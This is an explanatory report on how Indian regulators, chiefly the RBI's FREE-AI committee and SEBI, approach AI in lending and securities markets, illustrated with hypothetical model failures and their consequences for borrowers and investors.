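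More recent surveys show rapid growth in generative AI among banks. *Winning in the AI Era* (2026), a report by the consultancy BCG for the FIBAC banking conference, put the share of banks with generative AI uses under implementation at 10% in 2024, 44% in 2025 and 86% in 2026. "Under implementation" can include a pilot, and BCG thought banks had a long way to go before using generative AI at scale. It listed much the same obstacles as the RBI: data and infrastructure, skills, uncertain returns and regulation. BCG also advises banks on adopting AI, so it benefits if the subject looks urgent.

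Business Standard's *Indian banks bet on AI but hold back on scale* (2026) reported on a survey of 40 senior executives at 18 major banks and NBFCs by Zeta, a company that sells banking technology. Seven in ten chief data officers said their bank was actively using AI, and 30% said it had deployed AI at scale. Chief data officers were presumably only some of the 40 executives, so each ten percentage points may represent one or two people. The survey also found that banks used AI for tasks that staff could review, such as customer support, fraud detection and document handling, and used it much less for high-consequence decisions or for running a whole process.

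That caution may not last. In a survey of 24 banks by two industry bodies, reported in FinTech BizNews' *Cybersec* (2026), 48% expected AI-driven credit, underwriting and collections to disrupt Indian banking more than anything else in 2026, though this measures expectations rather than use. NBFCs may already be further along. RBI deputy governor S C Murmu said in September 2026 that they had increasingly adopted algorithmic credit scoring, according to Times of Oman, although the report of the speech gives no figure.

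None of these numbers can be compared with the RBI's 20.8% to calculate a growth rate, because they come from banks and large NBFCs, which were ahead in AI use in 2025 too. They also provide almost no information about small co-operative banks.

### Whether machine learning scores work for Indian borrowers

The surveys counted AI systems but did not test how well they worked. For credit scoring, the best evidence comes from lenders' own loan records. *Financial Inclusion and Alternate Credit Scoring for the Millennials* (Agarwal, Alok and colleagues, 2020) used records from a large Indian fintech lender to test whether data about a person's phone and social activity could replace a credit bureau score.

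*Fintech and Credit Scoring for the Millennial Generation*, Choi's slides discussing the paper, identifies the lender as CASHe, which operated only through a mobile app. The data covered 2016 to 2018. Loans ranged from $142 to $2,846 (very roughly ₹10,000 to ₹200,000 at the time) and lasted 15 to 180 days. The lender had 180,000 active customers, 75% of them repeat users. It asked applicants for a bank statement and a salary slip.

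Agarwal and colleagues found that a borrower's mobile footprint predicted both approval and default better than the credit score did. Adding measures of social connections from the borrower's call logs significantly improved the prediction of default. The result for default matters more because, if the lender already used phone data to choose borrowers, that data would predict approval whether or not the lender chose well.

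Agarwal and colleagues then used machine learning to predict whether applicants the lender had rejected would have repaid, since no one can observe this. They concluded that alternative scoring could extend credit to people who have no credit score without increasing defaults. This is encouraging, but it is a prediction about loans that nobody made. If the lender rejected some people for reasons that don't appear in the data, such as an evasive answer on the phone, their true default rate could be higher than the model predicts. Lending to a random sample of rejected applicants would show whether the prediction is right, at some cost to the lender.

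The results may also not apply to the borrowers whom regulators most hope to reach. The tailor, who has no salary slip, would have struggled to get into the sample. The RBI's digital lending rules also now bar lending apps from reading call logs, the data behind one of the study's main gains. The added privacy may justify losing this data, but claims about what alternative data can do for inclusion should take the loss into account.

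According to Outlook Money's *RBI Urges Banks To Use AI And Alternative Data*, Murmu said that the share of fresh businesses entering formal credit fell from 52% in 2022-23 to 42% in 2025-26, even though banks had gained richer data and better analytical tools. The decline shows that better tools do not widen access by themselves, but it doesn't show that AI failed, since lenders may have become more cautious for other reasons and most were not using AI to find such borrowers.

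There is even less evidence on unequal treatment. Agarwal and colleagues mainly compare people with and without credit scores, and that comparison does not show whether a phone-based score treats women, lower castes or religious minorities differently from others with the same ability to repay. There are reasons to expect differences. A woman who shares a phone with her husband leaves less data than he does, and a shopkeeper who deals in cash leaves less of a payment record than one who takes digital payments. A lender could check by comparing approval rates across such groups, and then comparing default rates among the approved borrowers in each. About 44 firms in the RBI's survey said they made some kind of bias check, but the survey findings do not include the results.

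## The FREE-AI committee's report of August 2025

The RBI set up the FREE-AI committee on 26 December 2024 and published its report on 13 August 2025, according to the RBI press release *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework* (2025). The RBI asked the committee to examine how financial firms in India and abroad used AI, how other regulators dealt with it, and what could go wrong. It also asked for a governance framework, with compliance requirements for banks, NBFCs, fintechs and payment companies. The committee did all of this. After hearing from firms, it also decided to put special emphasis on encouraging AI, and half of its 26 recommendations do so.

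### Members and method

The committee had eight members. Pushpak Bhattacharyya, the chair, is a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, and Balaraman Ravindran is a professor at IIT Madras. Debjani Ghosh was a fellow at NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and a former president of NASSCOM, the technology industry's trade body. The others were Abhishek Singh of the IT ministry, Rahul Matthan of the law firm Trilegal, Anjani Rathor of HDFC Bank, Sree Hari Nagaralu of Microsoft India, and Suvendu Pati of the RBI's FinTech Department.

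The committee's members knew how AI works and how a very large bank uses it, but none of them represented borrowers or came from a small lender or the RBI department that inspects lenders. The consultations did little to fill these gaps. The RBI report lists 19 meetings between February and May 2025, with RBI departments, State Bank of India, Microsoft, Infosys, consultants, lawyers and others. The committee's secretariat dealt with 58 organisations, mostly banks, NBFCs and fintechs. The inspection department presented on the first day, but neither list includes a consumer organisation or a co-operative bank. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a research group, was probably the closest to an outside public-interest voice.

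The committee insisted that lenders compensate customers for losses, but it went into much more detail about what lenders should document than about what they should tell rejected applicants. A consumer group would probably have pressed the committee to say more about the latter.

Besides the meetings, the committee used the RBI's two surveys, read the work of foreign regulators and international bodies, and checked the RBI's existing rules for gaps.

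### The sutras and the recommendations

The committee thought principles would outlast any particular recommendation, so it began with seven, which it called sutras, from the Sanskrit for "thread".

| Sutra | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1. Trust is the Foundation | AI should strengthen public trust in finance, and trust is not open to compromise |
| 2. People First | People keep the final say and know when they are dealing with AI |
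| 3. Innovation over Restraint | Other things being equal, responsible innovation comes before caution |
| 4. Fairness and Equity | AI should not discriminate, and should widen access to finance |
| 5. Accountability | The firm that deploys AI answers for the results |
| 6. Understandable by Design | The firm that deploys AI understands its outcomes |
| 7. Safety, Resilience and Sustainability | AI should be secure, withstand failures and use energy sparingly |

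Most of these would fit in any list of AI principles, but the fifth in practice stops an NBFC from blaming the algorithm or the vendor. The sixth is narrower than its title suggests, because it concerns whether the lender understands the tailor's score of 580 and doesn't address whether the tailor understands it.

The report groups its 26 recommendations under six "pillars". Recommendations 1 to 13 fall under infrastructure, policy and capacity, which are meant to enable innovation. They include shared data and computing, a sandbox for experiments, a fund and a standing committee on AI. Recommendations 14 to 26 fall under governance, protection and assurance, which are meant to reduce risk.

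Regulators, the government and industry bodies would carry out most of the enabling half of the recommendations, and lenders would carry out most of the risk-reduction half. The committee marked only five recommendations as short-term: the data infrastructure, the sandbox, the standing committee, inventories of AI systems, and public disclosure by lenders. The other 21 are medium-term, including all those under "protection".

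### Lighter compliance for small loans

Under recommendation 7, regulators would lower their compliance expectations "as far as is possible" for AI that brings underserved people into formal finance, while keeping basic safeguards. The committee's example was loans under ₹1 lakh (₹100,000), so the tailor's ₹60,000 loan would qualify. The committee argued that existing expectations, particularly on validating models, can deter lenders. This argument was slightly odd because the RBI's stricter rule on validating credit models was still a draft in August 2025.

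The cost of validation is still a real problem for small loans. Suppose an NBFC spends ₹20 lakh (₹2 million) a year validating a scoring model that it uses for 2,000 loans like the tailor's, which comes to ₹1,000 a loan. If the tailor's loan carried 22% interest and was repaid in twelve monthly instalments, he would pay about ₹7,400 in interest. Validation would take about a seventh of that interest before the NBFC had paid for funds, staff or defaults. On loans ten times as large, it would take little more than a hundredth.

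The committee's precedent was the "small" bank account, which people can open with simplified identity checks. Caps on the account's balance and transactions limit the damage if the bank opens one for the wrong person. A cap on loan size does not limit the damage from a bad model in the same way, because the same error may affect every applicant, and even a small loan of ₹60,000 is a lot of money to a borrower such as a tailor.

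The recommendation is also hard to reconcile with the committee's risk classes, which put credit underwriting in the highest class. A model that scores people for small loans would therefore be high-risk and also a candidate for lighter treatment. A model is also most likely to be wrong about first-time borrowers, because the vendor has the least data on them.

The committee wanted to keep some protections. Lenders would have to explain decisions well enough to show that they did not discriminate, and regulators would set guardrails against predatory lending and hidden charges. But the committee did not say which requirements should be removed. A regulator could safely cut some paperwork, for example by having directors approve routine changes to a small-loan model less often. Cutting the comparison of predicted with actual defaults would be a mistake, because that is how a lender would discover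 that its model does not work for the people it is supposed to include.

### Who pays when a scoring model fails

Recommendation 8 has a confusing name, the "graded liability framework". It grades how severely the supervisor treats the lender, not the lender's liability to customers.

Suppose the vendor in the loan example updates its model in April. The new version treats every month without a bank deposit as a month without income, which is wrong for people who are paid in cash. Over the next three months, the NBFC rejects 1,200 applicants it would otherwise have accepted and charges 800 borrowers 26% interest when they should have paid 22%. In July, an analyst notices that approvals for tailors and shopkeepers have halved.

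The NBFC compensates the borrowers, even though the vendor made the mistake. The committee called customer protection "non-negotiable" and wanted lenders to remain fully responsible for customers' losses. On a ₹60,000 loan repaid over a year, the overcharge comes to about ₹1,400. If all 800 borrowers had such loans, the NBFC would owe about ₹11 lakh.

The NBFC could then try to recover the money from the vendor, if its contract allows. The committee recognised that fault might lie with the lender, the developer or the data supplier, but recommendation 8 covers only what the customer is owed. An article published by Legal 500, a legal directory, lists the allocation of liability among the framework's unresolved problems.

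The 1,200 rejected applicants are in a worse position. They lost whatever they would have earned with the loan, such as the income from a second sewing machine, which is very hard to prove. An NBFC also has no general duty to lend. The committee did not explain how to value a wrongly refused loan, so the practical remedy is probably for the NBFC to rescore these applicants and invite them back. Many will have borrowed elsewhere by then, perhaps at a higher rate, and most will never learn that anything went wrong.

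After a first failure, the RBI would look at the safeguards the NBFC had in place. The committee named incident reporting, root cause analysis, regular red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), independent audits and transparency. If the NBFC had followed them, the RBI would not automatically take full supervisory action. It would give the NBFC a reasonable chance to fix the problem and credit for doing so. Here that would mean going back to the old version of the model, refunding the 800 borrowers, rescoring the 1,200 applicants, and adding a test for cash earners. An NBFC that had neglected the safeguards, or was grossly negligent, could not expect this tolerance even for a first failure.

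If the NBFC never adds the test and the vendor's October update brings the error back, the NBFC will have failed to deal with a problem it knew about. The RBI could then take full action, including penalties, depending on the severity of the case. The NBFC would compensate the borrowers as before.

Real cases would be harder to classify. The October update might handle cash income correctly but misread rent payments. Under the committee's wording, that could be either a second failure of the same model or the first failure of a different kind. If forty NBFCs use the vendor's model, each could call the April error its own first failure, and the RBI might excuse forty lenders for one untested update. A sensible supervisor would count failures by model as well as by lender, and would expect the other 39 lenders to act as soon as one had reported the problem.

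Few lenders would have qualified for this tolerance in 2025. In the RBI's survey, only 14% of the firms that used AI reported regular audits. So recommendation 8 is less generous than it sounds, and it might mainly give lenders a reason to adopt the safeguards.

### The safeguards

The committee wanted each lender's board to approve an AI policy, as boards already do for credit or cybersecurity. Without one, the committee argued, teams in the same lender might work with different ideas of acceptable risk, and directors might not know what AI the lender was using. The policy would also cover staff who use general-purpose AI tools to draft or summarise documents. The committee outlined a policy with eight headings, from purpose to vendor management, and suggested a review at least once a year.

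The most important part of the policy is how it classifies AI uses by risk, because a use's risk class affects how much testing and auditing the lender must do.

| Class | The committee's examples | Red teaming | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Summarising documents, sorting email | At least before deployment | Minimal internal audit |
| Medium | Chatbots, fraud detection | At least every six months | Internal audit in proportion to risk |
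| High | Credit underwriting, systems that make financial decisions or move customers' money | At least every six months | Detailed internal audit plus an independent outside audit |

Each lender would set its own classes, and the examples are only indicative. This gives lenders some incentive to classify systems too low, since a lower class costs less. Supervisors would have to check the classification before relying on anything that follows from it.

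Because directors would need to understand what they were approving, the committee suggested that boards bring in outside AI experts, particularly for high-risk systems, and where feasible appoint directors with experience of governing AI. It allowed two to three years for this because such people are scarce, and it warned against assuming that an IT expert would be sufficient.

**Product approval.** The committee wanted lenders' existing procedures for approving new products to cover AI products and to include checks on data quality, fairness, cybersecurity and customer protection. Reviewers independent of the people who built or deployed the system would sample its outputs, back-test it and confirm that it left out sensitive attributes. This last check can make fairness harder to assess. If a lender holds no information on applicants' religion or caste, it cannot easily find out whether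 its model treats those groups differently.

**Red teaming.** In the committee's example, testers question a model in unexpected ways to see whether it reveals account numbers it has memorised. For a credit model, they might invent applicants whose circumstances are unusual but legitimate. Testing the April update on a tailor with steady cash earnings and no bank deposits would have exposed the error in an afternoon. The committee wanted red teaming at fixed intervals and before every major update. Testing before updates may be the more useful half of the proposal, because a scheduled test in January would not have caught an error introduced in April.

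An audit would cover the data, the model and the decisions. The NBFC could do much of the data and decision audits itself, by checking income records and comparing approval rates for similar applicants, but it would need the vendor's help to audit the model. The committee also wanted supervisors to develop standard AI checklists so that lenders would know what inspectors would look for. In a related recommendation on continuity planning, it suggested that people review a sample of AI decisions, perhaps 1%, to catch a model that keeps running while its results get worse.

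**Disclosure to customers.** Lenders would tell customers whenever they were interacting with AI and let them switch to a person. Customers could also complain about decisions AI had made, and lenders would run campaigns explaining their rights. These proposals suit a chatbot well but do less for the tailor, who fills in a form and never interacts directly with the scoring model. The tailor could complain and reach a person, who might know only that the score was 580. Lenders would also describe their use of AI, their safeguards and the complaints they had handled in their annual reports.

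**Incident reporting.** The committee drew on aviation, where people report mishaps so that others can learn from them. A lender that reported an AI failure fully and corrected it in time would not face a penalty merely for what it had reported. The committee's sample form is short. The NBFC would tick "credit decisioning", name the model and the vendor, and describe what happened, the suspected cause and its response. It would also enter the dates when the failure occurred and was detected. These are three months apart in this case, and the RBI could infer a good deal from that about the NBFC's monitoring. However, the form records the impact only as low, moderate or high, and has no field for the number of customers affected or the money they lost, both of which the RBI would want to know if it were deciding whether to be lenient.

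### The argument about tolerance

The sutra "Innovation over Restraint" is milder than its title suggests. It favours innovation only when other things are equal and the innovation is "responsible". Hardly anyone opposes responsible innovation, so the sutra matters mainly when it is not yet clear whether a system is responsible.

Nobody can validate a credit-scoring model on farmers in Vidarbha until a lender has lent to them and seen who repays. A regulator that required this evidence before any lending would keep the farmers out indefinitely. The "Innovation over Restraint" sutra supports letting an NBFC lend to a few hundred farmers and measure the results, which seems right. It gives much weaker support to an NBFC that wants to start with 100,000. The committee called trust "non-negotiable" in the first sutra but did not rank the seven, so the sutras don't settle how much risk is too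 much.

The committee argued for tolerating some errors because AI is probabilistic, which makes them unavoidable, and because punishing every error would lead developers to restrict their systems until they were of little use. Its third reason was that failing to adopt AI is itself a risk.

The first of these reasons, that AI is probabilistic, is a good reason to excuse individual wrong predictions but a poor one to excuse a lender that did not test. Credit scoring was probabilistic long before AI. If a model predicts that 4 borrowers in 100 will default and 4 do, it has worked, and no supervisor would punish the lender for approving those four. The April update, by contrast, was an ordinary mistake that a test would have caught.

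The committee makes a better argument when it discusses incident reporting. The RBI cannot watch thousands of lenders' models, so it learns about most failures only if lenders report them. Lenders that expect a fine will be tempted to fix problems quietly, and the next lender will then make the same mistake. The comparison with aviation is limited because pilots are on the plane and have a strong personal interest in landing safely. An NBFC that wrongly rejects the tailor's loan application loses a few thousand rupees in interest and may never notice. It therefore needs another reason to look for such errors, such as the prospect of an audit or a penalty for ignoring them.

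The proposal surprised FinBox, a company that sells software to lenders. Although its customers stand to benefit, FinBox noted in its newsletter that the RBI has a reputation for putting consumers first, and asked "what could be the true cost of this unprecedented tolerance?" Customers would still receive compensation, and the tolerance depends on safeguards. But compensation does not reach everyone who is harmed, such as the 1,200 rejected applicants. The tolerance also weakens deterrence, because a lender that knows its first large failure will probably be forgiven may launch a little sooner than it should.

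Lenders worry instead that the committee's recommendations are too demanding. Firms told the RBI in 2025 that cost and a shortage of skilled people were already holding back their use of AI, and the recommendations would add to both. In most years, an NBFC with a single high-risk model would need two rounds of red teaming, two updates of its AI inventory, a policy review, an internal audit, an outside audit, drills for model failure and a public disclosure, with more red teaming for each major update. A large bank has departments for this work, but a small NBFC might have only one compliance officer, who has other duties too. The committee hoped that industry bodies would help with policy templates and a free toolkit for testing models. Legal 500 expected uneven adoption while the framework remained advisory, with large banks moving quickly and smaller NBFCs and fintechs delaying or diluting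 it.

On balance, the case for conditional tolerance is good, provided the RBI counts failures by model and considers how many people each one harmed. Recommendation 7 is harder to defend as written, because it could remove the checks that recommendation 8 relies on. It is unclear whether a small-loan lender that did not have to commission an audit could still claim the leniency reserved for lenders that had commissioned one.

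The RBI's leadership has remained consistent with the third sutra. In August 2026 the governor, Sanjay Malhotra, said that banks should see AI as more than a risk and use it responsibly, according to TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans*.

### What became of the recommendations

By December 2026 the RBI had turned many of the governance and protection recommendations into non-binding guidance, mainly through the model risk guidance of 3 December. The table compares the recommendations with the RBI's draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), which it published for comment in June.

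| Recommendation | In the June 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Lighter compliance for small inclusion loans (7) | No |
| Graded liability (8) | No |
| Board-approved AI policy (14) | Yes, as part of a framework for all models |
| Governance across a model's life (16) | Yes |
| AI checks in product approval (17) | Partly: approval of each model, by the board's risk committee if high-risk |
| Telling customers they are dealing with AI, with a human alternative (18) | Yes |
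| Red teaming (20) | Yes, with no fixed interval |
| Plans for model failure (21) | Yes |
| Reporting AI incidents to the regulator (22) | No, though lenders should review incidents themselves |
| AI inventory (23) | Yes for each lender, but no sector-wide repository |
| Independent outside audits (24) | No, though internal audit has a role and contracts should allow audits of vendors' models |
| Public disclosure (25) | No |

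EconoTimes reports that the final guidance still has the board's risk committee approve high-risk models and keeps the provisions on human oversight. The RBI referred to the FREE-AI committee's report in the guidance and said more AI-specific requirements might follow, but gave no date.

The draft included most of the duties the committee proposed for lenders but none of the leniency. An NBFC that followed it would do the testing and documentation without any promise about how the RBI would treat a first failure. The RBI can still be lenient case by case, but a lender deciding whether to report an embarrassing error cannot count on it. Under the draft, each lender's arrangements should match its size and complexity and the risk of its models. That could help a small NBFC, but it is not a special concession for small loans.

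The RBI took up data governance (recommendation 15) separately. In July 2026 it proposed that lenders set up a board-level data governance committee and keep a "single source of truth" for each data element, as the news agency ANI reported in *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs* (2026). Lenders would also appoint data owners, stewards and custodians, according to Business Today's *RBI wants banks to appoint data owners, data stewards, data custodians* (2026). The proposal covers data in general, but it would help with AI because if a model uses income data wrongly, someone would be responsible for knowing what the income field contains. The RBI invited comments until 17 August.

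### The national guidelines of November 2025

In November 2025 the IT ministry adopted the same seven sutras, including "Innovation over Restraint", in its *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which apply to every sector. The ministry credited the RBI's committee. Balaraman Ravindran, a member of that committee, chaired the group that drafted the national guidelines, which helps to explain why the sutras were reused.

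The national guidelines are voluntary and, in line with the official view at the time, did not call for a separate AI statute. They also discussed graded liability, but in a different sense, in which responsibility would depend on a firm's role in the AI supply chain, how risky the use is, and whether the firm took proper care. In the loan example, this suggests that the vendor whose April update caused the trouble would bear some responsibility, which recommendation 8 leaves to the contract. But because the guidelines are voluntary, the NBFC could not use them to make the vendor pay.

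## SEBI's rules on AI in securities markets, 2019 to 2026

SEBI already had binding rules on AI when the IT ministry published its voluntary guidelines in November 2025. Since 2019, SEBI has required brokers, exchanges and mutual funds to report their AI systems, and since February 2025 it has held firms responsible for what their AI tools produce, including tools they bought. In June 2025 it consulted on how firms should test and govern those tools. It was still preparing the resulting guidelines in late November 2026.

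### The 2019 reporting duty

SEBI introduced the duty to report AI and machine learning systems in three circulars. The first, *Reporting for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) applications and systems* (2019), applied from January to stockbrokers and to depository participants, the firms through which investors hold shares electronically. Later that month SEBI extended the duty to stock exchanges, clearing corporations and depositories, and in May to mutual funds and the companies that manage them.

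SEBI wanted an inventory of AI in the markets so that it would be ready to make policy. It also worried that firms could easily exaggerate in advertisements what AI would do for investors' returns, because it considered most AI systems "black boxes". It defined AI broadly, to include chatbots, neural networks, decision trees and any system that uses feedback to adjust its own settings.

Under the January circular, a broker fills in a form for each system within 15 days of the end of the quarter. The broker gives the system's name, the date it came into use and its purpose, such as order execution, advice or identity checks. The broker also states whether an outside provider helped build the system, what claims the broker has made about it, and what safeguards prevent abnormal behaviour. The exchange compiles the forms and sends SEBI a report within 30 days of the end of the quarter.

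The compiled report leaves out much of the useful information. Suppose a broker recommends shares using a tool bought from a vendor, advertises that the tool beats the market, and has one employee review its output on Fridays. SEBI's template for the exchanges has columns for the broker, the system's name, its purpose, and the results of any system audit or inspection, but not for the advertising claim or the Friday review, both of which the broker has to describe to the exchange. SEBI can ask the exchange for the broker's original form, but it would first need a reason to look.

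Neither document has a field for the number of clients affected, the money at stake or the provider's name. If forty brokers buy the same service and each sells it under its own brand, the compiled report will list forty differently named systems.

SEBI published some of what it had learned in *Assigning responsibility for the use of artificial intelligence tools*, a December 2024 memo to its board.

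| Type of firm | Reported uses of AI |
|---|---|
| Brokers and depository participants | Surveillance, order execution, identity checks, anti-money-laundering checks |
| Exchanges, clearing corporations and depositories | Surveillance, risk management, data and behaviour analysis, document review with generative AI, cyber security, chatbots |
| Mutual funds | Surveillance, customer service, cyber security, sorting customers into groups |

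The memo gives little information for almost six years of reporting. It has no counts, so readers can't tell how many brokers use AI to execute orders. It also omits investment advice, even though SEBI had given "robo advisors" as its example in 2019. One likely reason is that none of the three circulars was addressed to independent investment advisers, who register with SEBI separately. SEBI did learn from the list that AI had spread from back offices to work that affects investors directly, and it used this to justify its next step.

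The exchanges still enforce the reporting duty, which an August article in Chartered Secretary (2026), the journal of India's institute of company secretaries, called "the backbone of SEBI's visibility into the AI landscape". The National Stock Exchange set a firm deadline in an April 2026 circular, and a separate exchange circular from 2025 sets penalties for lapses. Firms that use no AI have to file a nil declaration, which is sensible because an exchange could not otherwise tell a broker without AI from one that had ignored the form. The penalties will probably make firms file on time, but they do less to make firms describe their safeguards accurately.

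### Responsibility for AI since February 2025

SEBI's *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Intermediaries) (Amendment) Regulations, 2025* (2025) added Regulation 16C to its rules for market intermediaries. A firm that uses AI is "solely responsible" for three things:

- the privacy, security and integrity of investors' and stakeholders' data, including data it holds on trust for others
- the output of the tools it relies on
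- compliance with the law

The rule applies whether the firm built the tool or bought it, and "irrespective of the scale and scenario of adoption", so a solo adviser who subscribes to one tool has the same responsibility as the largest fund house. SEBI's matching rules for exchanges and clearing corporations also took effect on 10 February 2025. Those for depositories took effect later, according to the law firm Fox Mandal.

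A broker has the same duties under Regulation 16C whether it licenses a vendor's model or outsources the work. This avoids a problem with the RBI's outsourcing rules, under which an NBFC's duties can depend on that distinction. But Regulation 16C does not give the broker or SEBI a right to examine the vendor's model, so the broker has to negotiate for access. The RBI's rules require contracts for material IT outsourcing to include such a right.

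The regulation also does not tell firms how to meet their responsibility. It does not require them to test a tool, keep records of its output or tell clients about it. SEBI told its board that assigning responsibility would "bring in more seriousness" among firms that use AI. That may work for a large broker with a reputation to protect, but a small adviser may take the rule just as seriously and still not know how to check a model.

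SEBI asked for public comments on the rule in November 2024, but it removed the comments, its summary of them and its analysis from the published board memo, citing confidentiality. Readers therefore can't tell from the memo who objected or how SEBI answered. The regulation has the same three parts as the proposal and still makes firms "solely" responsible, so any objections to the basic approach did not succeed. SEBI's approach is reasonable despite the obvious objection that a firm can't control a model it can't inspect. The firm chose the tool and can stop using it, while the client usually had no say in the choice.

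### When a bought-in tool gives bad advice

Suppose a retired teacher in Kochi has ₹20 lakh (₹2 million) and needs it in 24 months to buy a flat. Her SEBI-registered investment adviser uses a vendor's tool to draw up portfolios. After an update, the tool treats 24 months as 24 years and recommends putting ₹16 lakh into funds that invest in small companies. The adviser forwards the plan without noticing the error. The funds fall by 30%, and the teacher loses ₹4.8 lakh. A cautious plan with ₹2 lakh in the same funds would have lost ₹60,000, so the error cost her about ₹4.2 lakh.

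Regulation 16C makes an adviser responsible for the output of an AI tool, even if a vendor supplied it. If that output leads to advice that doesn't suit the client's circumstances, the adviser has probably also broken SEBI's separate suitability rule for advisers. SEBI could take enforcement action, according to a summary of the regulation by TaxGuru, a tax and law website.

Enforcement would not by itself return the teacher's money. Regulation 16C does not set out how to calculate or claim compensation. She would have to complain to the adviser, then use SEBI's complaints portal, and then go to conciliation or arbitration if the adviser still refused to pay. The regulation helps her mainly by removing one of the adviser's defences, but she would still have to show that the advice was unsuitable and what a suitable plan would have earned.

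The adviser could then try to recover the money from the vendor under their contract. The vendor might argue that the word "solely" places the whole responsibility on the adviser. This argument is fairly weak, since the regulation governs what a firm owes to investors and SEBI, and its wording does not stop a firm from buying a warranty. But if the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's subscription fee, perhaps ₹50,000, the adviser will bear most of the loss.

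An adviser who is responsible for a tool's output does not have to guarantee returns. If the tool had read the date correctly and recommended the cautious plan, the teacher would have lost ₹60,000 to an ordinary fall in the market, and the adviser would owe her nothing. A harder case is a tool that steers clients towards funds whose managers pay the vendor. Each recommendation might look suitable, so the teacher and the adviser probably wouldn't notice the pattern unless they compared many clients' portfolios.

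SEBI also requires investment advisers and research analysts to tell clients how far they use AI in their services. It directly regulates some providers of algorithmic trading programs for retail investors. Under a February 2025 circular, a provider whose program hides its logic from the user must register as a research analyst and keep a research report on each such program. If the logic changes, the provider must register the program again. This rule is easier to apply to a program with written rules than to a machine learning model that its provider retrains every week, because it is debatable whether new weights count as new logic.

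None of these rules would help the teacher if she had asked a general-purpose chatbot what to do with her savings, because Regulation 16C applies only to firms that SEBI regulates.

### The June 2025 proposals

On 20 June 2025 SEBI published a consultation paper, *Guidelines for responsible usage of AI/ML in Indian securities markets*, with principles in five areas. The principles cover most of what Regulation 16C leaves out.

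On model governance, SEBI proposed that each firm make a senior manager with suitable technical knowledge responsible for its AI, from development to monitoring. The firm would need independent audits of its models and a fallback plan in case a system failed. Its contracts with vendors would have to set performance standards and remedies for poor work. The contract requirement would probably matter most to the adviser in Kochi, because it would give a small customer a reason to ask for terms that the vendor doesn't normally offer.

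Firms would first test a model outside the live environment, under both normal and stressed market conditions. They would then run it on live data without acting on the results, a step called shadow testing. In the teacher's case, the adviser or vendor could have run the old and new versions side by side for a week. A client whose recommended shareholding jumped from ₹2 lakh to ₹16 lakh overnight would have stood out. Firms would also keep monitoring models after launch and store their inputs and outputs for at least five years. The teacher could use those records to prove that she had said 24 months.

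Under the fairness principle, a model should not favour or discriminate against any group of clients. Firms would use data that is broad and complete enough for the purpose, and check it for bias. In lending, unfairness usually means a refusal or a higher price. In securities markets it can also mean worse service, such as when a broker's tool fills large clients' orders first or offers its better research only to frequent traders. Some of these differences are legitimate because clients pay for different services, and a firm would have to decide which ones it could justify.

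Firms would also need a policy on data protection and cyber security for their AI systems and would report breaches and technical faults to the authorities.

The proposals on disclosure are the hardest to apply. Firms that use AI in ways that directly affect clients would disclose its purpose, risks, limits, fees and accuracy in plain language. Accuracy is easy to state for a tool that reads identity documents, but harder to state usefully for one that picks shares. A broker could truthfully say that 70% of its tool's picks rose last year, but if 75% of all shares rose, an investor would have done better by choosing at random. An accuracy figure without a benchmark, a time period and the effect of fees would be closer to the advertising SEBI warned about in 2019 than to a safeguard.

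SEBI proposed fewer requirements for AI that does not directly affect clients, such as a system that helps a broker's compliance staff search old emails. This is sensible because a firm that had to shadow-test and audit every office tool would have less time to test and audit the tools that can lose people money.

The word "directly" is a problem because an internal compliance tool can also harm clients. If a system that monitors transactions for money laundering wrongly flags a client's account on the day she needs to pay for a flat, and the broker freezes the account, she may lose her deposit. A better test would be what happens to a client when the tool is wrong and how quickly someone can correct the error. Under that test, software that can block an account belongs in the stricter tier, even though clients never see it.

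### Herding and dependence on a few providers

Regulation 16C regulates firms individually, so it does little about herding or many firms depending on the same providers. If thirty brokers' advice tools all recommend selling a drug company's shares after the same headline, each broker can defend its own recommendation, and none is responsible for the resulting fall in the share price.

When brokers' tools are similar, their errors cancel out less. Suppose 25 brokers each have a tool that sometimes leans too far towards buying and sometimes too far towards selling. If the tools' errors are unrelated, they largely cancel out, and the typical error of the group's average recommendation is a fifth of a single tool's. If the tools share a language model or a data supplier, and the correlation between any two tools' errors is 0.5, the group's typical error is 72% of a single tool's. Adding more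 brokers barely helps, since the figure would still be 71% with a thousand.

In the consultation paper, SEBI listed herding and concentration among the risks of AI, along with malicious use, model failure, poor explainability and unclear accountability. To reduce concentration, it suggested that firms use a wider range of providers and proposed closer monitoring of critical vendors. To reduce herding, it suggested using varied models and data, and monitoring for signs that firms' systems were acting alike. It also proposed watermarking AI-generated content to make fake financial news easier to identify.

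Using several providers protects a firm against an outage, but it does not necessarily reduce herding. If every broker uses the same two vendors, the whole market still depends on those two. Both vendors may also have built their products on the same underlying model, which a broker might not know. Small brokers can rarely afford a second provider.

SEBI is much better placed than any broker to see these connections, but it would need different data. The 2019 reports could help if exchanges passed on the name of each provider and, where known, the underlying model. SEBI could then count how many clients depend on each provider and model. This modest change to an existing form would probably do more to address concentration than general encouragement to diversify.

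India's exchanges already halt trading across the whole market when a main share index moves by 10%, and again at 15% and 20%, whatever the cause. A halt gives people time to check whether the news justifies the price, but it does not make their models less alike. A small company's shares can also fall a long way without moving the index, although most shares have their own daily price limits.

### The response to the proposals

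SEBI allowed three weeks for comments, until 11 July 2025. Lawyers' published commentary has explained the proposals more than it has opposed them. Avasarala and Kunhambu (2025), in *SEBI's consultation paper and the winds of AI governance*, noted that with no general AI law and a government reluctant to regulate heavily, sector regulators had become more active. Dewan, in *AI Roulette*, a column for the legal news site Bar and Bench, argued that markets need the tiered guidelines to benefit from AI while containing risks that are opaque and could be catastrophic.

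Cost is probably the strongest practical objection. An exchange can afford to store inputs and outputs for five years, run shadow tests and commission independent audits. The adviser in Kochi, who might earn ₹15 lakh a year, could not afford an audit of a vendor's model and would get little from the vendor by asking. The vendor could commission one audit for all its customers at a far lower total cost, provided SEBI accepted it. SEBI's chair, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, has since confirmed the tiers but did not answer specific criticisms in his 2026 speeches on the guidelines.

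### The guidelines still to come

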